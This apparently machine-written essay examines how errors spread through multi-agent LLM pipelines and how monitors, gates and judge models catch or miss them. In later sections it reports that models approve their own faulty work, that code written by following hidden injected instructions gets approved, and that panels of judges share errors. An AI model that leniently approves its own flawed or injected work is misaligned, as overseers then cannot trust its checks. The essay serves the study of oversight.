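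Two of those five, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, seem to have relied on how doubtful the original post sounded. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, both models accepted most of the claims that had a single origin, so they would probably also accept a guess that was stated confidently.

A model that can identify a weak source may still omit the warning from what it passes to the next step. When asked directly, GPT-4o classified the sources correctly in 97 of the 100 cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. Adding a label is an easy way to repair a handoff, although a wrong label would presumably spread just as easily.

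Unsupported claims can also pick up new details as they pass between agents. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) started with claims that the available evidence could neither support nor refute. They passed each claim through five agents and asked every agent for a "verified" summary, but gave the agents nothing to verify the claim with. They measured the share of facts in each summary that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported. When the same model ran all five steps, this share rose from 21% after the first agent to 31% after the fifth. With five different models, it rose from 6% to 59%, but the order of the models never changed, so some of that rise may be due to which models came last.

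Cao and Dou then passed each claim along in a structured record with its source, evidence and support status. In the same-model chains, the share of unsupported facts stayed at about 2% or less. The format may partly explain this, because an agent that has to fill in a field labelled as the claim is likely to copy the claim. The word "verified" in an agent's message means little unless the record shows who checked the claim and against what.

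Voting doesn't solve the problem if all the voters read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed accepted rumours more than half the time under a majority vote. The rate stayed above 50% even when a judge who could read the original material reviewed their reports.

Independent sources may also be getting harder to find. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) searched a collection in which AI had generated 67% of the pages. More than 80% of the evidence returned was AI-generated, yet the accuracy of the answers stayed stable. A company that tracked only accuracy would not notice that its evidence had become less diverse.

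### Testing without a right answer

An invariance check avoids the oracle problem because it needs only a relation between two answers, as in the metamorphic tests described earlier. Emma's application scores 7.1 under her own name and 7.6 under Daniel's. Let s be the score that this application deserves. Nobody knows s, but if sex is irrelevant to the job, it is the same for both versions, and therefore

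|7.1 − s| + |7.6 − s| ≥ 0.5.

At least one of the scores must be wrong by 0.25 or more, but the check doesn't show which. The agent may have scored Emma too low or Daniel too high, and if s is 5, it scored both far too high. With a shortlist threshold of 7.5, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, and the check doesn't show which one.

If the monitor has ruled out noise, the check is complete in Barr and colleagues' terms, because two correct decisions will always match. It is not sound, because two identical mistakes will also match. A gate can use a mismatch as a reason to hold a decision, but not to change it in a particular direction. Raising Emma's score to 7.6, for example, would assume that Daniel's was right.

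### Outcomes that arrive late and carry old bias

Outcome labels record what eventually happened, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a new employee did well. They could show which of two inconsistent decisions was right, but they can arrive years too late for a gate to use, as with COMPAS. For rejected job applicants, they may never arrive.

They can also carry past discrimination. Suppose a company once hired 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each did good work. Their managers gave good ratings to all 50 of those men but only 40 of those women, and rated everyone else poor. The company now tests two assessors on the old applications, using the managers' ratings as ground truth. The fair assessor selects the 50 men and 50 women who did good work. The biased one selects the 50 men and 40 women who got good ratings.

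| Invented results | Fair assessor | Biased assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Men with good ratings selected | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Women with good ratings selected | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Men with poor ratings selected | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Women with poor ratings selected | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Agreement with the ratings | 95% | 100% |

The biased assessor gets a perfect score and satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal selection rates for men and women with the same outcome. The fair assessor fails that test and appears to favour unsuitable women. A monitor that used these ratings as ground truth would push the company towards the biased assessor.

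A counterfactual check doesn't use the ratings, so swapping names could expose the biased assessor if the assessor reacts to names, but not if it marks down career breaks. Other outcomes have similar problems. For example, if a court's reoffending records count arrests, a group that the police watch more closely will appear to reoffend more often.

### Errors in the answer key

Even labels that researchers prepare specially for testing fact-checkers contain mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 public benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so they narrowed the search:

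1. Four language models judged every item and explained their verdicts. In about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. Three model judges reviewed the explanations, one for completeness, one for logic and one for whether each step was justified. Seo and colleagues kept only items whose explanations passed all three, which left 344.
3. Two people examined each of these items, and a second round dealt with some of their disagreements.

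In these carefully argued disagreements between the models and the labels, the labels were wrong more often (117 cases, or 6.7% of the whole set) than the models (68 cases). The other 159 items (9.1% of the set) were ambiguous.

The two people initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items. Some disputes were about how precise a statement has to be, for example whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a statement that gives 1000. Others depended on outside knowledge, such as whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

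Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and rescored the verifiers. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

| Verifier | Score before (rank) | Score after (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
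| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically to verify facts. On the original labels, it scored slightly higher than o1, a much larger model, but after the clean-up it scored 4.2 points lower.

Part of that drop may come from the search method, which looked for bad labels only where at least one of four large general-purpose models disagreed with them. A wrong label that matched all four models' verdicts would have stayed in the set, and MiniCheck would have lost points for a correct answer. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, which removes the most obvious conflict, but the other large models may tend to make the same errors. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered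 and rebalanced the items.

### Who checks the checker?

A company that uses a model to judge its agents needs to know whether the judge is right. It could check the judge with a stronger model, but then it would need to know whether that model is right. Kadaboina describes this regress in software testing, where tests meant to settle disputes between reviewers can miss bugs, and writing better tests brings back the problem the reviewers were there to solve.

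The regress has no logical end, but in practice a company can stop it at something it is willing to defend. For simple facts, that can be an exact comparison with a trusted record, which needs no judge. For everything else, the most practical options are errors the company plants itself and a small sample labelled by experts.

Planted errors can serve as ground truth because the company knows what it changed. It could take 100 forms, alter one figure on each and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90, its catch rate for this kind of error is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 95%. To test for bias in the same way, the company can secretly instruct a test copy of the assessor to take half a point off women's scores, then check whether the monitor flags the pattern. Mughal and Bilal found that only 13 of the 83 studies they reviewed planted faults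 to test the oracle, while 52 compared the oracle with a known one.

Planted errors can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, because the unaltered cases may contain errors nobody has noticed. Kadaboina ran into this problem in a small trial with 100 programming exercises. Three panels, each with three model reviewers, checked the reference solution to each exercise and a copy with a planted bug. By majority vote, each panel caught 98% of the bugs, but the panels also flagged 27% to 51% of the reference solutions, which were supposed to be correct. The panel that flagged the fewest reference solutions flagged 5% of those from one of the two exercise collections and 42% from the other. Some of the flagged solutions had real defects that the tests had missed. Kadaboina can't say how much of the difference between the collections these defects explain, partly because only one person reviewed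 the flagged solutions.

An expert-labelled sample fills this gap. Two recruiters could independently compare 200 randomly chosen forms with the résumés and mark unclear cases as ambiguous. This would take each recruiter about 13 hours at the pace of Seo and colleagues, who needed about four minutes per item. The forms that both recruiters consider correct would then show how often the monitor raises false alarms.

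With both rates, the company can estimate how many of its live forms contain errors, even though it doesn't know which alarms are correct. If c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and F the share of forms that the monitor flags, then

share of forms with errors = (F − f) / (c − f).

Suppose the monitor flags 12% of forms, catches 90% of planted errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct forms. The estimated share of forms with errors is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. This assumes that the monitor catches natural errors as often as planted ones, but CHARM caught natural errors less often. With CHARM's 76% catch rate for natural errors, the estimate would rise to 9.9%.

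## Where in the pipeline should the check sit?

A company with a good fact-checker and a trustworthy reference still has to decide which handoff to check. In the hiring pipeline, a program could compare Nadia's extracted team size, 14, with her résumé as soon as the extractor finishes, or after the writer drafts the recommendation. By then the writer may have replaced the number with "extensive management experience", leaving no figure to compare.

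This is a good reason to check early, and the main experiment on the subject led to the same recommendation. Its evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because unlike the late check, the early ones could correct errors.

### A wrong cost figure becomes a story

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-agent pipeline that reports on companies' finances. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never sees the filings.

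In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise over the previous year. The writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to the supply chain. The reviewer approves the report because its parts are consistent with each other. The 8.3% rise implies a previous figure of about $65.7 billion. If that figure was right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%.

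To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark based on real filings. They planted 346 numerical errors in the researcher's output, two or three per question, before the analyst read it. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Two detectors then examined each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as a suspicious auditor without access to the correct answers. The other was a program that compared the numbers in the output with the benchmark's answers and evidence, and with the researcher's output before the errors were added.

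| Output examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by number matcher | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Nearly all of the decline came from the analyst and the writer, which transform the figures. The reviewer, which mostly edits, made little difference. A live system would probably do worse than the matcher because it would have no clean copy of the researcher's output.

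The decline in the table may have occurred because errors became harder to recognise or because the wrong numbers dropped out of the text. When Singh and Pawar later ran the pipeline on another model without any checks, 96.8% of the planted figures were present in the researcher's output but only 60.7% in the final report. Some of the decline is therefore probably due to figures that later agents left out. An omitted figure can still do harm. If the $71.2 billion disappears but the 8.3% stays, the error survives, but a search for the original number will miss it.

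Singh and Pawar also tested whether better models could find errors without a reference. They gave four more models the researcher's output, where the errors should be easiest to spot. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5 87.0%. These models found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A growth rate that is several points off may look absurd, but $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing.

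Newer models may do better, but better reasoning can't refute a believable number without a source to check it against. The detection rates are also hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar don't report how often the models flagged correct figures, and a model that flagged every figure would have scored 100%.

### Gates against a check at the end

In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second ran a number matcher on the finished report. The third ran the same matcher at every handoff, as a gate that marked wrong figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

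| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates cut the number of surviving errors from 210 to 56, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it is done at all.

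The comparison doesn't establish this, because the gates differed from the end check in two ways. They ran earlier, and the errors they found could be corrected. The end check could only record errors, since no agent came after it to fix them. It didn't change the report, so the 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check can only be variation between runs.

A fairer end check would replace the wrong figure or send the report back to the writer. It might still do worse than the gates, because it would also have to find the 8.3% and the sentence about the supply chain. Singh and Pawar didn't test such a check, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from timing.

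### How many errors really escape?

Singh and Pawar describe an error's progress as a Markov process, in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, in that order. Singh and Pawar treat the rest as the probability of escaping each gate and multiply:

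0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

By this calculation, the three gates together should catch 89.4% of errors. They actually caught 76.9%. The calculation assumes that the next gate is as likely to catch an error the previous gate missed as any other error, and that assumption does not hold here. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the later gates caught only five of them. If the misses were independent, the later gates would have caught about 48.

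The likely reason is that all three gates ran the same program against the same reference. If the program couldn't match a figure at the first handoff because of the figure's units or rounding, it probably couldn't at later handoffs either. Repeating a check at every handoff therefore adds much less protection than the formula suggests.

The claim that 89.3% of errors had escaped by the last gate is also misleading, because the percentage is a share of all 346 errors, including those the pipeline had already removed. The table gives recalculated catch rates based on the wrong figures still in the text at each gate. These rates are approximate because the calculation assumes that a gate could catch only those figures.

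| Gate | Wrong figures still present | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| After the analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| After the writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

The last gate is still the weakest, but it caught almost half of the remaining errors, and the earlier gates had presumably caught the easiest ones. In the earlier experiment without any gates, the matcher found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, although it had the clean copy to compare against. A checker with a good reference could therefore find most of the errors that reached the finished report.

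Singh and Pawar advise companies to invest in the first gate, which caught 261 of the 266 errors detected. But catching an error didn't always remove it. After the first gate, 70.2% of the planted figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. The gap was wider one step later, in the writer's output, where 24.6% appeared with checks and 65.9% without. At least 174 of the second gate's 179 catches were errors that the first gate had already caught, so the second gate may have served mainly as a reminder. Singh and Pawar never ran the first gate alone, so it is unknown how well it would have worked without the second.

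### Caught but not corrected

In 87 of the 266 caught cases (32.7%), the next agent dropped the wrong figure without replacing it, despite the gate's instruction to use the correct value.

If the 14 is deleted from Nadia's form and isn't replaced, the assessor may conclude that she has never managed anyone. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input. In the hiring pipeline, a program could replace the 14 with the 4 from the résumé before the assessor sees it. This works only if the oracle supplies the correct value, which a name-swap check doesn't.

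Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower consistency score of the gated reports, 3.93 compared with 4.44 for the end check. The gates' actual effect may be smaller than this 0.51-point drop. The end check didn't alter the reports, yet they scored 0.28 higher than the reports from the pipeline with no checks, so variation between runs could account for more than half of the drop. The score also doesn't measure whether the figures are true, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of the errors the gates removed.

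### Chains in which errors fade

Later agents don't always make matters worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and every earlier answer, unlike the agents in the financial pipeline.

In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a false claim, and 7.3% made one worse. Another 15.2% deleted a claim or corrupted a correct one, which helps explain the drop in accuracy.

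However, the order of the models may have produced much of this improvement. GPT-5.3's average score across the whole study equals the average for all the first agents, and Llama's equals the score of the third agents to six decimal places. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. The score could have fallen because Llama does better than GPT-5.3 on this measure wherever it sits in the chain. Agents plausibly correct more when they can see the original question, but Jamshidi and colleagues would need to change the order of the models to show it.

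### The first step that looks wrong

Suppose the writer looks up Northline and adds, correctly, that it had nine employees. A monitor rejects the draft because nobody can lead a team of 14 in a company of nine. The contradiction first appears in the writer's output, but the error began with the extractor. Rewriting the writer's instructions would not stop the extractor from misreading résumés.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the written reasoning of single models. An ordinary step-by-step verifier checks whether each step follows from the ones before it and flags the first step that fails. The paper's method also checks whether each step supports the next one. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the method splits that part of the reasoning into smaller steps and checks those. It then lists up to five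 possible sources of the error, repairs each one to see whether the conflict goes away, and uses this evidence to choose the likely origin.

On 450 pieces of medical reasoning, the new method found the first wrong step in 36.9% of the faulty cases, averaged over four models, compared with 25.7% for a forward-only method. But it also rejected 30.2% of the correct cases, while the forward-only method rejected 22.6%. On school mathematics, the new method found at most six percentage points more of the errors, and with one model it found no more.

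The new method did better relative to the forward-only method as the reasoning got longer. On an arithmetic puzzle, the new method scored 98.4% at the smallest size, compared with 99.4% for the forward-only method. At the largest size, it scored 56.5%, compared with 46.6%. This fits the idea that an error in longer reasoning can carry through more steps before it becomes apparent.

A gate has to pass or block an output before the next agent acts, so it can't use evidence that depends on what that agent does. A method that relies on such evidence is better suited to tracing an error after an alarm. A company should treat an alarm at a handoff as a sign that something went wrong there or earlier, not as proof that the last agent was at fault.

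Tracing errors through agent runs is harder still. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 693 runs from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. People marked the responsible step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Of the thirteen models tested on finding that step, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, with the five commercial models averaging 11.6%. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more.

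These scores understate how well models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues discarded any run on which four judge models fully agreed. Newer models may also score higher. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time.

When GPT-5 read a whole run at once, it found the step responsible for an error in 32.7% of cases. This rose to 42.7% when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first error it noticed. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 19.0% to 35.9% with the same change. Reading step by step made little difference to whether the models could tell that a run contained an error, and it more than tripled the amount of text GPT-5 had to process. Checking at each handoff therefore seems more useful for locating errors than for detecting them.

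### Writing a check for each handoff

A verifier told only to "verify this output" has to guess what the next agent needs. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that writes the checks before the work begins. A planning model divides the task into parts, gives every input and output a fixed name and format, and writes tests for each part, either as short programs or as instructions to a verifier model. If an output fails any test, the agent tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner makes a new plan.

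In the hiring pipeline, the extractor might have to return a whole number called "team_size", and a test could compare it with the number on the résumé. The assessor would receive the same named value instead of finding it in a paragraph.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the other agents. The table compares VeriMAP with a pipeline that had a general-purpose verifier, and with GPT-4.1 working alone.

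| Task | GPT-4.1 alone | Pipeline with general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Difficult programs | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP beat the general verifier on every task, by up to 12 percentage points. Its lead over GPT-4.1 alone was much smaller on some tasks, and was only 0.4 points on competition mathematics. The experiment changed the plan, the handoff format and the checks together, so it can't show which of them helped.

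One of the mathematics problems shows why it helps to pass on the original material. The task was to find a value of x that never solves an equation, whatever the value of a constant in it. An agent proposed 2 and -2, but -2 always solves the equation. The general verifier received only the intermediate result and accepted both values. VeriMAP had also passed the original equation to the last step, where a short program caught the mistake.

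Passing the checks was still weak evidence that an answer was right. On competition mathematics, 58.8% of VeriMAP's answers were wrong, and 55.4% (apparently of all tasks) were wrong but passed the checks. This is partly because the system keeps trying until an answer passes, so the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones its checks can't recognise. On difficult programs, the checks stopped more of the wrong answers but also rejected correct work in 21.6% of cases.

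### When the gate is wrong

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested gates that use fixed rules and no language model. Each gate compares a handoff with a written contract that lists, for example, permitted discounts or insurance limits. In one simulated insurance claim, the agents were about to pay €1,310 when the contract allowed €810, and the gate stopped the payment.

The tests covered six simulated workflows with six to 15 agents each. The first version of the paper reported that the gates improved all six. Elina later found that the scoring for three of the workflows counted any early halt as a success, even if the gate had stopped correct work.

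Elina then reviewed all 94 halts by hand. The gates had stopped a planted error in 45 cases and an error that nobody had planted in 13. One halt was a legitimate request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms. If false alarms count as failed work, the gated pipelines scored below the ungated ones in four of the six workflows.

Singh and Pawar's gates wrongly rejected a correct value in only one of 266 interventions, but they could check values against a benchmark's answers. Elina's gates depended on someone choosing the right rules and settings. Eight of their false alarms occurred because the gates treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. A hiring gate could make the same mistake with an applicant who has never managed anyone, and a fixed rule would repeat it for every such applicant.

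### When the pipeline itself is broken

A fact-checker can also fail because the agents around it aren't properly connected. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an early version of an auditing system with two known faults. Its extractor read every document as if it were an invoice, and the agent meant to compare documents never received the other documents.

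The researchers analysed 220 completed runs, 100 of which contained one planted error. Some monitors looked for problems within a run, and others compared runs or checked whether every expected document had been processed. Together they raised 10,453 alerts, but the pattern of alerts was the same with and without the planted errors. One monitor produced 10,057 of the alerts, mainly because the extractor was using the wrong template.

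Boston and colleagues conclude that the scope of a monitor determines the type and severity of the failures it finds. Their evidence is thin because they assigned each monitor a severity level in advance, and only one or two monitors produced nearly all the alerts at each scope. The structural monitor raised an alert in every run, but according to a footnote, the simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so the expected count was 20 when there were only ten documents.

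A broken connection can hide every factual error downstream of it. If a software fault sends the assessor an empty form for every applicant, a check on the assessor's claims about team sizes has nothing to examine. A company should therefore run a few known cases through the whole pipeline before it treats a lack of flagged errors as a good sign. Comparing runs also helps, because a team size of 14 looks suspicious only when it appears for every applicant.

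### Early checks, structured handoffs and provenance

The best place for the first factual gate in the hiring pipeline is directly after the extractor, because the form and the résumé contain the same kind of information there and a program can compare them line by line. This choice follows from what each agent does to the text, so it doesn't depend on the disputed escape rates.

The later gates should run different checks, because repeating the same number matcher at each one would mostly miss the same errors again. The gate after the assessor could test whether Nadia's experience meets the job description, and the one after the ranker could check that the order matches the scores. A final check could compare the writer's draft with the résumé, since the writer can introduce new errors.

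Late corrections may do harm. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which corrections that are too late or too strong can make agents' beliefs swing further and further from the truth, though experiments with real models were inconclusive.

The evidence for structured handoffs is promising but incomplete. Chains that used Cao and Dou's structured records passed on far fewer unsupported facts, and VeriMAP did well with named values. Singh and Pawar list the comparison between their gates and structured handoffs as an open question. A structured record gives the next check an exact place to look for a false number, though it doesn't correct the number itself.

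Provenance is a record of where each piece of information came from. For Nadia's team size, it would include the résumé line, the agent that read it, and any check the figure had passed. With such a record, the reviewer in the financial pipeline could have opened the filing and found the $63.1 billion.

A company should also test its provenance check on handoffs it knows to be correct before letting the check block anything. In 22 of Elina's 35 false alarms, settings left over from earlier trials made the gates require a source for the data, and the gates then failed to detect sources that the agents had attached to individual fields.

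Provenance also has to cover calculations and conclusions. If the analyst's 8.3% links to the cost figure, and the writer's paragraph links to the 8.3%, the system can trace a correction to the cost figure through to both. Without those links, the report could have the right cost and still blame the supply chain for a rise that never happened.

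## Does a checking model repeat the mistakes of the model it checks?

In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, the later gates caught few of the errors that the first gate had missed, because every gate ran the same program. A language model that checks another language model can fail in a similar way. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the extractor's errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% get past both, because the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

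A checking model usually repeats some but not all of the mistakes of the model it checks. A model checking its own work repeats many of them. A different model of similar or greater ability tends to catch more, but its errors are rarely independent of the first model's.

### Two ways to count shared mistakes

One common measure of error correlation is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated this rate for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average rate was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

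More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as sharing an error. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same developer also agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on Helm. But choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

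Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a human's. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. The true correlation between the models' errors may be lower, because an unusual human rating would make every model seem to err in the same direction. Still, if the assessor underrates Emma, a second model could easily do the same.

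In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They asked 18 models whether an agent's output met a single requirement. People had labelled all 2,458 items, which came from research reports and records of coding agents at work. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding.

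The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Both are wrong on five of the same questions, and on three of those they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure gives a correlation of 3/5, or 60%. The overlap is 5/35, or 14%, if it is defined in the usual way, as the number of questions both models get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong.

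The tasks also differ. Exam questions test what a model learned in training, and models trained on similar text may have the same gaps. Peng and colleagues' verifiers were given the relevant text, and their errors were often about how strictly to interpret a requirement. Some verifiers accepted partial evidence, while others applied conditions that the requirement didn't mention.

Which measure is more useful depends on how the checker works. If it solves the task itself and compares answers, it lets an error through only when it makes the same one, so Kim and colleagues' measure is relevant. If it only accepts or rejects answers, it can be wrong about an item in just one way, and the overlap between the two models' errors matters more.

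Even an overlap of 16% is above the roughly 4% expected from independent errors. That estimate assumes each of the three models misjudged roughly 5% to 9% of the research items, as their scores suggest. A second verifier could still help a lot. If two verifiers are each wrong on 8.5% of items and their errors overlap by 16%, both are wrong on about 2.4% of items.

### What a panel of judges is worth

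Some developers use a panel of models and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither, as an entailment-based fact-checker does. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

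effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel counts as k full votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

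The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a gate shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as proof that an output is correct.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the panel might look better on plain facts. But it was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help either, and the most correlated pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

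### Gaps in knowledge

A model can miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, judges its own work leniently, or is influenced by the earlier conversation. Checking the work in a new conversation may help with the last two problems, but it can't supply missing knowledge.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, and on average accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. To find out whether seeing the proposed answer had swayed the models, the researchers asked them to solve the same questions again without it. In 79.0% of cases, the models gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one, so the proposed answer can't have caused those errors.

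Feeding the verdicts back to the models over five rounds of self-correction fixed only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 67% and 96% of these answers ended up wrong and accepted.

A checking model's knowledge gaps do less damage when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A person who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules. But a model that doesn't know when a company was founded can't tell whether a proposed date is right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across nine benchmarks, with verification helping most on logic and mathematics and less on questions that depended on factual knowledge. For factual questions, a source such as Nadia's résumé is more useful than another model's memory.

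### Leniency towards a model's own work

Jin and colleagues also had all six models judge one another's wrong answers, without saying which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the low end of this range and 93% at the high end.

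But this isn't clear evidence of favouritism. The verifiers weren't told whose answers they were reading, and a model may accept a wrong answer for the same reason it gave that answer.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separated a model's leniency toward its own actions from gaps in its knowledge by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared. In one version, the user presented the action in a new conversation, and in another, it appeared in the existing conversation as something the model had just done. They tested ten models on tasks such as fixing software bugs and handling email.

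When models rated their own bug fixes in a new conversation, their ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a fix from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Models were more lenient in these two settings, and the increase was greater for faulty code than for working code. In another test, some of the code was written by following harmful instructions hidden in the files, and a model was five times as likely to approve that code when it was presented as the model's own.

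Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. A company that wants an assessor to check the assessor's own scores should therefore start a new conversation, not just remove the assessor's name. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

This bias is easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes by GPT-5 that the researchers had presented as Claude's own, the area stayed at 0.99. A company that tests a self-checking agent on stored examples from another model could therefore get an excellent result and still have a poor monitor. The company needs to test the agent on work the agent has just produced.

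Models can also judge their own work too harshly. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Different reviewers then judged the same solutions, and Gemini revised any they rejected.

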